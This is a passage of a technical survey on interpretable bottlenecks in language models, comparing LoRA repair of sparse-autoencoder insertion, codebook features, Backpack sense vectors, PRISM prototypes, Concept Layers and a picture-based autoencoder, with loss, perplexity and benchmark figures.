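Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the SAE as it is and change the language model. They use LoRA, which keeps each weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. For a matrix of 2,000 by 2,000 and a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ together hold 64,000 numbers, compared with 4 million in $W$. With the frozen SAE in place, they train only these numbers, to minimise

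$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p \,\|\, q_{A,B}\right),$$

where $p$ is the unmodified model's next-token distribution and $q_{A,B}$ is that of the adapted model with the SAE inserted.

Where the adapters can go depends on the type of SAE. A TopK SAE has a fixed L0, so the layers on both sides of it can change safely. A JumpReLU SAE has no fixed L0. If the layers below it could change, training would lower the KL divergence by pushing more scores over their thresholds, which lets more information through. The KL loss doesn't penalize this, and a penalty on the number of active units would have no useful gradient. Chen and colleagues therefore adapt only the layers after a JumpReLU SAE, so that its inputs and active units stay the same on any given text.

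This restriction also limits what the repair can do. If the SAE sits on the residual stream, the later layers receive only its reconstructions at every token position. Adapters in those layers can make better use of the information in the SAE's units, but they cannot recover what the SAE has discarded.

After 15 million tokens of training, LoRA closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap on *Gemma Scope* SAEs. The remaining gaps were 0.01 to 0.17 nats, or a perplexity 1% to 19% above the unmodified model's. Chen and colleagues reached a given loss 3 to 20 times faster with LoRA than with end-to-end SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, and 2 to 10 times faster on Llama-3.2-1B. In some runs, though, the end-to-end SAE ended with a lower loss than LoRA once it had trained for long enough.

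They also tested the models on MMLU (exam questions), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending to a passage) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). With the SAE inserted, the adapted models generally scored higher than the unadapted ones. This comparison measures how much the adaptation helps. The performance still lost is the difference between the adapted model's score with the SAE and the original model's score without it, and halving the loss gap does not guarantee halving that difference.

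On one TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen found that fine-tuning the SAE worked slightly better than adapting every layer of the model, and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE. This suggests that for a JumpReLU SAE, which requires leaving the earlier layers unchanged, retraining the SAE would help more than adapting the model.

### Several SAEs at once

Following a computation from layer to layer requires concept units at more than one depth, but the loss rises quickly as SAEs are added. Chen and colleagues inserted three SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B and measured a total loss of 3.55 nats, which LoRA adaptation reduced to 2.45. With seven SAEs, the loss was 7.83 nats, equivalent to an even guess among about 2,500 tokens. Adaptation reduced it to 2.78 nats, or about 16 tokens, which made the model usable again, but its perplexity was still 39% higher than that of the adapted model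 with three SAEs.

Errors compound partly because they can add up in the same direction. Let $e_1$ be the first SAE's error by the time it has passed through the layers up to the second SAE, and let $e_2$ be the error that the second SAE adds. For small errors, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(e_1+e_2)^{\top}F(e_1+e_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}e_1^{\top}Fe_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_2^{\top}Fe_2 + e_1^{\top}Fe_2 .$$

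If the two errors are unrelated, the last term averages to zero and the increases in loss add. If every SAE has the same kind of error, for example because each drops the same low-variance direction, the last term is positive, and seven equal errors can increase the loss by up to 49 times as much as one.

The second SAE also receives hidden states unlike those it was trained on, which can increase its own error. In the earlier example, the three units scored 3, 1 and 2.6 for the state $(3, 1)$, and the SAE with one active unit kept the first. Suppose an SAE in an earlier layer has shifted the state to $(2.4, 1.6)$. The scores become 2.4, 1.6 and 2.72, so the SAE keeps the third unit instead and returns $(1.63, 2.18)$ rather than $(3, 0)$. A shift of length 0.85 in the input has moved the output by 2.57, and a different concept now appears to be active.

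Published results therefore depend on whether the errors can accumulate. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three tests for transcoders. The mildest replaces one MLP at a time. Another replaces all of them but computes each transcoder's activations from the original model's hidden states. Only the error-propagating test gives each transcoder hidden states that earlier transcoders have distorted, as happens when the replacement model runs on its own.

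*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds a sparse transcoder to every layer of a base model, so that together they imitate a second model. It also trains these replacement layers to work when mixed with the second model's original layers. A model with $L$ layers has $2^L$ possible mixes, about a billion when $L$ is 30, which is too many to train on them all. The paper instead uses a *bridging loss*, which runs one model up to some layer, passes its hidden state to the remaining layers of the other, and penalises the KL divergence at the output. This discourages hidden states that work only with the replacement's own later layers. The loss comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which trains transformers in which most weights are zero instead of using an SAE.

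### Why the gains do not add up

If each repair fixed a different fault, using two of them should close more of the gap than using one. Karvonen found almost no extra benefit. He placed a small linear correction after a TopK SAE, so that the model received

$$y = h' + UVh',$$

where $U$ and $V$ are thin matrices like those in LoRA. This gave about 60% of the improvement that he got from fine-tuning the SAE, but added very little when he applied it to an SAE that he had already fine-tuned. Even a rank-2 LoRA on the SAE's own weights captured more than half of the benefit. He concludes that SAEs trained on reconstruction loss share a common source of error that is easy to correct.

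The algebra supports this reading. Since $h' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b'$, the corrected output is

$$y = (I + UV)W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + (I + UV)b',$$

which is just the output of another decoder of the same size. The correction adds no units and gives the later layers no new information. The better decoder was available during ordinary training, but the reconstruction loss favoured a different one. Shrinkage cannot be the whole explanation either, because Karvonen ran this test on a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty.

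A similar pattern appears when researchers use a model's own neurons instead of SAE units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) keeps only some of the neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B. This initially damages predictions more than transcoders do. Training a linear map on the pruned output lowers the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, even though the squared error remains much higher. Adding terms to the map reduces the squared error but does not improve the KL divergence.

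However, the three repairs usually leave a large part of the loss gap. Most of the reported reductions are between 20% and 60%, measured on different models and SAEs. The remaining gap may come from information that a few dozen active units cannot carry. If so, closing it would require more active units or a model that depends on less information from the layer.

### What happens to the concept units

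To see how the repair affects the concepts, Karvonen fine-tuned SAEs from *SAEBench* on 15 million tokens and ran the benchmark's tests before and after. In ReLU SAEs, single units became better at detecting known concepts. Scores also rose on RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one attribute of a thing, such as the country a city is in, without changing another, such as the language spoken there. But they got worse at removing a spurious cue from a classifier. TopK SAEs changed less, improving on the spurious-cue test and declining on RAVEL.

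SAEs that Karvonen trained end to end from the start did noticeably worse on several of these tests than ordinary SAEs, despite similar losses. He suggests that the cause may be the order of the training data, because end-to-end training has to process whole passages and cannot shuffle individual hidden states. When he raised the batch size of the fine-tune from 2 passages to 32, which should weaken this effect, the scores hardly changed. That counts against his explanation, although he did not run the same check on full end-to-end training. He also raises the possibility that the end-to-end units are closer to what the model uses and that the tests favor tidier concepts than the model has, but nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to check this against.

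The short fine-tune therefore looks like the safer choice for a developer. It achieves most of the possible reduction in loss and starts from units learned by ordinary training, but the developer still needs to test separately how it affects the intended use.

### Whether the adapted model is still the model of interest

Karvonen's main objection to LoRA is that many researchers want to analyse the original model. Suppose a company wants to know why its deployed model refuses a certain request. An SAE in an adapted copy may show that a unit for "weapons" raises the probability of refusal, but part of that effect could come from the adapters. The match between the two models' outputs is evidence that they behave alike on ordinary text, but weaker evidence that they compute their answers in the same way. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with KL-only SAEs, even though they kept all the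 model's weights frozen.

The objection is much weaker if the company deploys the adapted model with the SAE inside it. The model then uses the SAE's units to compute the answers users see, and the main question is whether the remaining loss is acceptable. Such a model is fully a concept-bottleneck model, although its units still have no labels chosen in advance.

If the layers before the SAE are adapted, they could learn to pass information that the SAE used to discard through whichever units are active. The loss would fall, but descriptions of the units written before the adaptation might no longer fit. Anyone who adapts a whole model around a TopK SAE should therefore recheck the descriptions afterwards.

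### Training the model and the SAE together

The repairs above all hold either the model or the SAE fixed. Lai and Heimersheim, in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, trained both at once, on a scale far below any useful language model. Theirs had four layers and hidden states of length 64, and it learned to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. They attached SAEs before and after the transformer blocks and added the SAE losses to the usual cross-entropy:

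$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lambda_i\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruct},i}}{\|X_i\|} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity},i}\right).$$

$L$ is the number of SAE positions, and $\|X_i\|$ is the length of the hidden states at position $i$. Dividing by this length matters because the model can now change its own hidden states and could otherwise lower the reconstruction loss just by making them shorter.

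The SAE losses shape the model's weights during training, but the model still passes on its original hidden states. After training, Lai and Heimersheim discarded the SAEs and fitted new ones to the finished model to check that the weights themselves had changed. With about 50 active units, the new SAEs had smaller loss gaps at every layer than SAEs fitted to a normally trained model, although some individual runs at layer 3 were worse. The loss gap was also smaller when they inserted SAEs at all layers at once.

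The model's own cross-entropy ended slightly lower than that of the control, so this kind of training did no visible harm. But the model was overfitting a small dataset, and the extra losses may have helped by reducing the overfitting. Lai and Heimersheim report that coefficients that are too large harm the model. They acknowledge that a model could lower the gap by packing several concepts into one unit, which would make the model less interpretable, though they saw no sign of this in the units they examined.

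*Proof of concept debugger for a small LLM* also used a frozen model of the same kind, with 216,000 parameters. At each layer, end-to-end JumpReLU SAEs with about 10 active units raised the loss by less than 0.05 nats. The project used the SAEs to trace which units led to a predicted character. It restored the original hidden state before each new layer to keep errors from compounding, so these small loss increases apply to one layer at a time.

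Chen and colleagues cite a proposal by Lai and Huang (2024) as another attempt to train more interpretable models with SAEs. Lai has since called the LoRA method more practical than his own. He thinks the field still lacks a method in which the SAE's units and the model's weights influence each other without either having to be frozen.

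## Models trained with unlabelled codes, sense vectors or prototypes

Developers can also train the units and the model's weights together on next-token prediction, so that each adapts to the other. Three designs do this without labels. Codebook models restrict hidden activations to sums of entries from a learned list, Backpack models learn several vectors for each word, and PRISM learns prototypes that stay close to hidden states from its training text.

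### Codes that are either on or off

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, use *vector quantisation*, which replaces a vector with entries from a fixed list. The list is the *codebook*, and its entries, the *codes*, are vectors learned in training. For an activation $a$, the layer finds the set $S$ of the $k$ codes with the highest cosine similarity to $a$ and returns their sum:

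$$a' = \sum_{i \in S} c_i, \qquad \mathrm{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\|a\|\,\|c_i\|}.$$

A TopK SAE also keeps $k$ units, but it scales each one by an activation strength, whereas a code is either on or off. If the three directions in the worked example are used as codes and $k = 1$, the layer returns $(1, 0)$ for the state $(3, 1)$. It returns the same vector for $(6, 2)$, because doubling a vector's length does not change its cosine similarities. A TopK SAE would return $(3, 0)$ and $(6, 0)$. Vector quantisation therefore prevents one form of leakage, in which a unit carries extra information in its strength. It also passes on much less information. Choosing 8 codes out of 10,000 conveys at most 91 bits, compared with 16,384 bits for a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers.

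As with JumpReLU's thresholds, a slight change in $a$ usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. Tamkin and colleagues therefore use the *straight-through estimator*, which copies the gradient at the layer's output back to its input, as if the layer had passed $a$ on unchanged. Among the codes, only the selected ones receive a gradient.

They fine-tune a pretrained transformer with the codebooks in place, on the loss

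$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \mathrm{MSE}\big(a', \mathrm{sg}(a)\big).$$

The second term, the mean squared error, keeps the codes close to the activations they replace. Without it, the codes can grow indefinitely, since cosine similarity does not depend on length. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats $a$ as a constant, so this term moves the codes towards the activations without changing the activations. Tamkin and colleagues found this important for avoiding damage to the model.

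A codebook is placed after each attention head or after each MLP, and the residual stream bypasses the codebooks. The table gives results for Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, on Wikipedia articles. The baseline is the same model fine-tuned on those articles without codebooks.

| Model | Loss | Token accuracy | Loss gap | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5% | – | – |
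| Attention codebooks, $k=8$ | 2.74 | 46.7% | 0.33 | 1.39 |
| Attention codebooks, $k=64$ | 2.55 | 48.4% | 0.14 | 1.15 |
| MLP codebooks, $k=100$ | 3.03 | 42.5% | 0.62 | 1.86 |
| MLP codebooks, 16 groups of $k=64$ | 2.57 | 48.5% | 0.16 | 1.17 |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8% | 0.31 | 1.36 |

With 8 codes per attention head, the 410M model predicts about as well as an ordinary model with 160M parameters. The MLP codebooks do well only in the grouped version, which splits the MLP's output into 16 parts and gives each part its own codebook. This version uses 1,024 active codes per token in each layer, as many as the hidden state has dimensions, so little of the sparsity remains.

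In a smaller experiment, whether codebooks appear to help or hurt depends on the baseline. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, a one-layer model with attention codebooks had a loss of 1.66 nats, compared with 1.82 for the pretrained model it came from. Fine-tuning that pretrained model without codebooks lowered its loss to 1.57, so the codebooks raised the loss by 0.09 nats.

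In another test, a gap of the same size accompanied a serious failure. Tamkin and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 two-digit states, each of which can move to 10 others with equal probability. With one active code at every attention head and MLP, the loss rose from 1.179 to 1.269 nats and token accuracy fell by about one percentage point, but the share of legal moves in generated sequences fell from 97% to 64%. The randomness of the moves alone accounts for about 1.15 nats per digit, so most of the ordinary model's loss is unavoidable and a small increase can represent many mistakes. Raising $k$ to 128 brought the share of legal moves back to 96%.

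These results depend on fine-tuning the whole model. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the 410M model and trained only the codebooks on next-token prediction, accuracy fell from about 46% to 31%. A model trained from random weights reached 39%, but it lacked Pythia's pretraining, so this result is weak evidence of how well codebook models would perform if trained from scratch on enough text. The codebooks also made generation with the 410M model 69% slower with a simple implementation and 51% slower with a fast search for the nearest codes.

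Codebooks restrict how many units are active and what values they take, but much of the computation remains opaque. When only the attention heads or only the MLPs have codebooks, the other component is still ordinary. A code's role can also be hard to infer from the words where it is active. One code for fighting was active on "the" but not on the neighbouring word "quarrel", perhaps because the model stores information at nearby positions and retrieves it later through attention.

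In their survey of intrinsically interpretable models, Gao and colleagues note that the published results are for fairly small models and leave open how codebooks behave at larger scales. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, have since applied vector quantisation to Llama-2-7B, but only to analyse it. They assign each word a single code from its hidden state at layer 28 and train a separate decoder to predict the hidden state at layer 32. Llama's weights stay fixed and its predictions do not pass through the codes, so the method does not affect its perplexity. The decoder also receives the unquantised states, so accurate reconstruction would not show that the codes alone are sufficient.

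Garg and colleagues also update the codes differently, moving each code to a running average of the vectors assigned to it, without using a gradient. A *commitment loss* pulls the encoder's outputs towards their codes, whereas Tamkin and colleagues only allow the codes to move towards the outputs.

### Several vectors for each word

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, restrict the content of the units and how they combine. A Backpack gives every word in the vocabulary $k$ *sense vectors*, usually 16, which are the same wherever the word appears. For "science", one sense vector favours continuations such as "fiction" and another favours "experiments". The final hidden state at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the sense vectors $C(x_j)_\ell$ of all words so far:

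$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, C(x_j)_\ell, \qquad \alpha_{\ell ij} \ge 0.$$

The output head turns $o_i$ into logits, so each sense vector adds its own share to the logit of every token.

This structure allows edits that apply in every context. In "The CEO believes that", a preference for "he" over "she" comes largely from the word "CEO", since replacing it with "nurse" reverses the preference. Hewitt and colleagues found that job titles tend to have one sense vector associated with gender. Halving that vector halves its contribution to the difference between the "he" and "she" logits wherever "CEO" occurs, if the weights stay the same. In an ordinary transformer, the effect of such an edit would depend on how the later layers process it.

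The model is not sparse, however. For each of the 16 senses, the weights over the context sum to one, so a prediction at the end of a 512-token passage can draw on 8,192 vectors. Hewitt and colleagues use a full transformer to calculate the weights, and this calculation is opaque. A reader can see that a sense of "CEO" raised the probability of "he", but not why it received that weight.

They trained Backpacks at three sizes on 52 billion tokens of web text. They compared each Backpack with a transformer the same size as the one that computes the weights on its sense vectors. Each cell below gives the Backpack's figure first. LAMBADA tests predictions that depend on distant context, and BLiMP tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

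| Parameters | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40M / 30M | 31.5 / 34.4 | 24.7% / 21.3% | 75.6% / 77.8% |
| 100M / 70M | 23.5 / 24.5 | 31.6% / 29.7% | 76.2% / 80.4% |
| 170M / 124M | 20.1 / 20.2 | 37.5% / 34.9% | 76.3% / 81.9% |

The largest Backpack needs 37% more parameters, nearly all of them for the sense vectors, to match the transformer's perplexity. An ordinary transformer with 170M parameters would probably have done better than either, so the comparison understates the loss in performance at equal size. As the models grow, the Backpack's advantage in perplexity shrinks from 8% to almost nothing, and its deficit on the BLiMP grammar test widens from 2.2 to 5.6 points. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect a much larger Backpack to perform as well as its transformer. The grammar scores may be weak because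 grammar depends on combinations of words, which a Backpack can express only through the weights on its sense vectors.

In a shorter training run of the 100M version, using more sense vectors per word lowered perplexity, from 38.6 with one to 29.3 with 4, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64.

*Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applied the same formula to Chinese. Larger models have since used a similar sum before the output head without tying each unit to one word. Steerling-8B, by Madsen and colleagues, is the largest model in these studies. Some of its units are named concepts, whereas PRISM, which Guide Labs developed with Harvard, has only unlabelled units.

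### Prototypes tied to training examples

PRISM stands for Prototypes for Interpretable Sequence Modeling. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, trained versions with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens. The layer compares the final hidden state $h$ with $K$ learned vectors $p_i$, the *prototypes*, and takes the cosine similarity as the activation. It sets negative values to zero and keeps only the $k$ largest, so activations lie between 0 and 1. The logit of token $y$ is then

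$$\ell_y = W_y \cdot e + \sum_{i} a_i\,(W_y \cdot p_i), \qquad e = h - \sum_i a_i p_i.$$

Each prototype has a fixed effect on the vocabulary. For example, one raises the logits of "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio" after "San". Although activations cannot be negative, a prototype can lower a token's logit if $W_y \cdot p_i$ is negative.

An SAE's directions need not resemble any real hidden state. To keep the prototypes close to real examples, Ley and colleagues add two clustering terms to the cross-entropy and reconstruction losses. For a batch of $N$ token positions $t$, these are

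$$R_1 = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} \max_t\, a_{t,i}, \qquad R_2 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \max_i\, a_{t,i}.$$

$R_1$ pulls each prototype towards its most similar hidden state in the batch, and $R_2$ pulls each hidden state towards its most similar prototype. A researcher can then interpret a prototype by looking up the training passages whose hidden states lie nearest to it.

PRISM passes on the error term $e$, so the layer discards nothing in normal use. Any increase in perplexity must therefore come from the extra losses, which change the hidden states the model learns. The table compares PRISM with ordinary GPT-style models that have the same transformer layers and were trained on 10 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests.

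| Parameters | Training text | Perplexity, GPT | Perplexity, PRISM | Loss gap | Accuracy, GPT | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | FineWeb-Edu | 21.45 | 23.56 | 0.09 | 44.23% | 42.91% |
| 350M | FineWeb-Edu | 17.83 | 20.22 | 0.13 | 46.20% | 44.88% |
| 760M | FineWeb-Edu | 16.18 | 18.38 | 0.13 | 47.35% | 45.22% |
| 1.6B | FineWeb-Edu | 15.24 | 15.96 | 0.05 | 48.89% | 48.95% |
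| 1.6B | Nemotron-CC | 15.50 | 17.90 | 0.14 | 49.67% | 47.32% |

The small gap for the 1.6B model on FineWeb-Edu does not show that larger models lose less performance. Ley and colleagues describe it as a later, stronger run, and it had 16,384 prototypes with 32 active, while the smaller models had 8,192 with 256 active. On Nemotron-CC, a model of the same size had the largest gap in the table. It needed between 40 and 50 billion tokens to reach the perplexity that the GPT model reached with 10 billion. The loss looks milder in average accuracy, which fell by no more than 2.4 points, but these averages are noisy. More than half of the drop at 760M comes from BoolQ, a yes-or-no test.

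The layer itself is cheap. At 1.6B parameters it adds 1.7% to the model's size and slows training by 2.7%.

Ley and colleagues tested how much the error term contributes by removing each part of the logit in turn from 124M models trained on TinyStories. With 16 active prototypes, removing the error term raised the loss by 0.64 nats, which nearly doubles perplexity. With 64 active, the increase was 0.20 nats. Removing the prototypes instead raised the loss by about 8 nats or more. The prototypes clearly contribute most of the prediction, although this larger increase resembles the loss from zeroing a residual stream, which is an extreme baseline. The increase from removing the error term is closer to how much a strict bottleneck would raise the loss, but a model trained without the error term might learn to do better. The larger models have small reconstruction errors, but that alone does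 not show that they could predict well without the error term.

On the same stories, the clustering terms themselves raised the loss by only 0.008 nats at the standard setting, while the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest hidden state rose from 0.18 to 0.99. When Ley and colleagues fitted prototypes to an already trained GPT model, the loss was the same or slightly lower, but this similarity reached only 0.47. Training with prototypes from the start also made the hidden states easier to compress. A separately trained SAE raised PRISM's loss by 0.26 nats, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary GPT model. Lai and Heimersheim saw a similar benefit in their much smaller model.

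PRISM restricts how many prototypes are active, the sign and size of their activations, and how they combine. The layer does not explain why a particular prototype is active, because the transformer that produces $h$ is as opaque as any other. The error term also has no description, which limits what an edit can establish. Ley and colleagues reduced sexual content by suppressing 86 prototypes in the 1.6B model. A language model judge's average rating for such content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 2, while its rating of text quality barely changed. But they subtracted five times each prototype's contribution, which removes the prototypes' support for particular tokens and also pushes the model away from those tokens. The result shows that the edit can control the behaviour effectively, but not that these prototypes were its only source.

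## Concept Layers and the Pixel Auto-Encoder: fitting a pretrained model to human-chosen units

Codes, sense vectors and prototypes have no names until someone examines where they are active. A developer can instead choose the units first and fit an existing model to them. *Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025) uses Wikipedia categories as the units, and *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (Furuichi and Tan, 2026) uses small pictures. Both systems drop the error term, so later layers receive only what the chosen units can express.

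### Selecting concepts without labelled text

Bidusa and Markovitch take each concept's direction from the model, so they don't need concept labels, which Koh and colleagues needed for their training images. They run a short text about the concept, such as its name or definition, through the layers below the bottleneck and scale the resulting vector to length one. The concept's score is the dot product of this vector with a hidden state.

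They choose the concepts by searching the graph of English Wikipedia categories, in which "Sports", for example, leads to "Sports venues". *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization* (2022) had already used this graph to describe hidden states, with a method that can take every category at a set distance from the root. The newer search is designed to find categories that separate the texts in a sample corpus, which can be general text or text from one task. For each category $c$, it computes $V(c)$, the variance of the texts' scores. A subcategory $s$ is eligible if the gain $V(s) - V(c)$ exceeds a threshold. The search repeatedly picks the category whose eligible subcategories have the highest average gain and adds those subcategories to the set, until it has 100 concepts. If it runs out of candidates, it lowers the threshold, eventually below zero.

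The search scores each concept separately, so it doesn't penalize near-duplicates. One of the selected sets contains both "Sport by year" and "Sports by year". The set for Yelp reviews includes "Pubs" and "Food and drink", but also "Veto" and "Germanic religion", which few people would look for in a review.

### Projecting onto the concepts and back

If the concept directions are the rows of a matrix $M$, the layer computes

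$$z = Mh, \qquad h' = M^{+}z,$$

where $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$. The result $h'$ is the shortest vector with the same concept scores as $h$. Everything in $h$ at right angles to all the concept directions disappears.

For the state $(3, 1)$ and two concepts with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the scores are 3 and 2.6. The SAE in the earlier example added up these two directions, and their overlap made the sum overshoot to $(4.56, 2.08)$. The pseudo-inverse corrects for the overlap and returns $(3, 1)$ exactly. With only the second concept, it returns $(1.56, 2.08)$, and the layers above cannot recover the rest of the state.

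The model in Bidusa and Markovitch's experiments has hidden states of length 384, so 100 concepts leave out at least 284 independent directions. Two hidden states that differ only in those directions become identical. Because there is no sparsity step, all 100 scores go on to the next layer, although a person would normally read only the highest few.

The output $h'$ depends only on the space the concepts span. Any other 100 directions spanning the same space would give the same $h'$ and the same accuracy, so high accuracy is not evidence that the model uses these particular categories.

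Near-duplicates also make edits harder to control. Lowering one score while keeping the others fixed moves the hidden state at right angles to all the other concept directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99, changing one score by 1 without changing the other requires moving the hidden state a distance of about 7. A small edit to "Sport by year" could therefore have a large effect just because "Sports by year" is also in the set.

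### Further training and results

Bidusa and Markovitch then "weld" the concept layer to the model by training the layers above it to keep their hidden states close to the original model's at each stage. They freeze the layers below it because the concept directions were computed with them. For the general-purpose version, training took 15 passes through a collection of Wikipedia articles, or about five and a half hours on one GPU. A developer can add a second concept layer afterwards, but only above the first, since training the layers below the first would invalidate its directions.

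They tested the method on all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a six-layer model that turns text into a vector and does not generate text. One version has a concept layer between the fifth and sixth layers, and the other adds a second between the fourth and fifth. For each model, they trained a small classifier on the output vectors. The table gives accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the share of predictions that match the original model's.

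| Model | AG News (4 topics) | Yelp (positive or negative) | DBpedia (14 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.63 | 90.78 | 98.25 |
| General concepts, one layer | 91.78 (95.57) | 90.44 (94.28) | 98.39 (98.86) |
| General concepts, two layers | 91.75 (95.42) | 90.54 (93.22) | 98.32 (98.68) |
| Task concepts, one layer | 91.86 (95.89) | 90.84 (94.43) | 98.32 (98.80) |
| Task concepts, two layers | 91.78 (96.45) | 91.11 (94.04) | 98.32 (98.70) |

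Accuracy hardly changes, even though many individual predictions do. With one layer of general concepts, 5.7% of the Yelp reviews get a different label. Since there are only two labels, every change either creates or corrects an error. The accuracies imply that about 3.0% of reviews went from correctly to incorrectly classified, and 2.7% went the other way. Training a new classifier may account for some of these changes, but Bidusa and Markovitch did not measure how often two classifiers trained on the original model agree with each other.

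They also reused the original model's classifier without retraining it. Accuracy on Yelp fell from 90.78% to about 87.7% with general concepts and to between 89.5% and 89.8% with concepts chosen for the task. It fell by less than one point on AG News and by less than half a point on DBpedia. The new classifiers recovered these losses, so the output vectors still contained the information needed to predict the label, but in a form the old classifier could not use as well.

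These results provide little evidence about how much performance a text-generating model would lose. The labels contain at most 3.8 bits per document, far less than next-token prediction requires. Bidusa and Markovitch leave generative models to future work, so they report no perplexity.

To demonstrate editing, they turned down the "Economy" concept in the Yelp model. The model then classified some negative reviews that complained about prices as positive, including one about a $7.25 margarita. They give only a few examples and don't count how often the edit worked or how many unrelated reviews changed classification.

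### The cost of capacity and the cost of readability

A bottleneck can lower performance because its format is too small for the information the model needs, or because requiring its contents to match things people recognise may rule out more efficient ways to use the format. For Concept Layers, a developer could separate these two effects by comparing the 100 concept directions with 100 directions chosen only to preserve the hidden states, training the layers above the same way in both cases. Bidusa and Markovitch did not run this comparison, but Furuichi and Tan ran a similar one with pictures.

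### Hidden states as pictures

The Pixel Auto-Encoder sits inside LFM3-1.7B, a 24-layer language model from Liquid AI with hidden states of length 2,048. Furuichi and Tan placed it at the output of layer 14, counting from zero, with nine layers above it. At each token position, an encoder with one hidden layer turns the hidden state into 1,024 numbers between 0 and 1. The system rounds each number to one of 32 levels, which correspond to 32 colours ordered by brightness, and the resulting 1,024 pixels form a 32-by-32 picture. A decoder, also with one hidden layer, turns the picture back into a hidden state. As in codebook models, training passes the gradient straight through the rounding step.

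The 1,613 target pictures come from *Mulberry Symbols*, a set of drawings catalogued by Open Symbols that helps people with impaired speech to communicate. For each concept, LFM3 wrote 20 paragraphs using the word in a specified sense. Furuichi and Tan averaged the hidden states one token before the word to get a concept vector. The vector for "ram" therefore represents the model's state when it is about to write "ram".

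At each position in the training text, the concept vector most similar to the hidden state determines the target picture. This assigns a picture even where none fits, such as at many commas, so Furuichi and Tan weight each position by

$$w = \frac{\min\{b-a,\ \max(0,\ s_1-a)\}}{b-a}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)/\tau}}.$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the highest and second-highest similarities at a position, and $a$ and $b$ are the median and 99th percentile of $s_1$ over all positions. The first factor is 0 up to $a$ and rises to 1 at $b$, so half of all positions get a weight of zero. The second factor is 0.5 when $s_1 = s_2$ and approaches 1 as the gap between them grows. For example, a position where $s_1$ is halfway between $a$ and $b$ and exceeds $s_2$ by $\tau = 0.01$ gets a weight of $0.5 \times 0.73 \approx 0.37$.

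Training has three phases:

1. The encoder and decoder train for 6,000 steps on reconstruction loss alone. The pictures are not recognisable at this stage.
2. They train for another 150,000 steps on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}}$. The image loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}}$ is the squared difference between each picture and its target, multiplied by $w$.
3. The encoder, decoder and lower layers stay frozen while LoRA adapters train on layers 15 to 23, to bring the next-token probabilities closer to the unmodified model's. This is the same repair as LoRA around a frozen SAE.

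### The ablation

To find out how much damage came from the format, Furuichi and Tan trained a second version for the same 150,000 steps without the image loss. They tested on 220 Wikipedia articles not used for training. The loss gaps below are calculated from the perplexities.

| Version | KL divergence | Perplexity | Loss gap (nats) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0 | 19.5 | – | – |
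| Pictures without image loss | 0.118 | 20.8 | 0.06 | 0.144 |
| Pictures with image loss | 0.392 | 26.2 | 0.30 | 0.303 |
| Pictures with image loss, after LoRA | 0.310 | 24.5 | 0.23 | 0.303 |

The second and third rows show the effect of the image loss before LoRA, which is the right comparison because Furuichi and Tan did not adapt the version without that loss. Both versions use the same picture format, encoder and decoder, but the image loss more than triples the KL divergence. Making the pictures recognisable therefore accounts for about 70% of the divergence before LoRA and nearly 80% of the loss gap. LoRA closed a little under a quarter of the gap, compared with 30% to 55% around frozen SAEs.

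The image loss does the most damage where its weight is highest. The KL divergence was 0.971 in the tenth of positions with the highest weights, compared with 0.242 where the weight was zero. The image loss raised the reconstruction error from 0.164 to 0.601 in the top tenth, and from 0.132 to 0.214 where the weight was zero. The two errors were close without the image loss, so the hidden states in the top tenth were not much harder to reconstruct to begin with. One likely reason the error rose even at zero-weight positions is that all positions share an encoder and decoder, so fitting pictures at some positions leaves less capacity for the others.

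How much performance the model loses for readability also depends on the target for reconstruction error. Furuichi and Tan aimed for 0.33 and adjusted $\lambda$ automatically during training to reach it. A lower target would have put less weight on the pictures and probably preserved more of the model's performance.

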